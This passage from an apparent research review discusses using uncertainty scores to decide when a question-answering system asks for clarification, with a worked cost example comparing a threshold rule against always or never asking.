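Nahum and colleagues come closer to testing that choice. They used uncertainty scores to decide when to ask the user for clarification on AmbigQA. Among the uncertainty-based rules, a version of their method that uses only clarifications gave the most accurate final answers, but by modest margins.

Whether such a rule is worthwhile also depends on the burden of asking for clarification. Suppose half of all questions are ambiguous, and answering an ambiguous one without clarification carries a penalty of 10. The highest AUROC in the newer tests of Hou and colleagues' method is 0.72. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold can then correctly identify about 66% of ambiguous questions and 66% of unambiguous ones. Using that threshold is better than always asking only if the penalty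 for each clarifying question is above 3.4, and better than never asking only if it is below 6.6. Moving the threshold would widen this range, but a system whose users hardly mind an extra question could ask every time.
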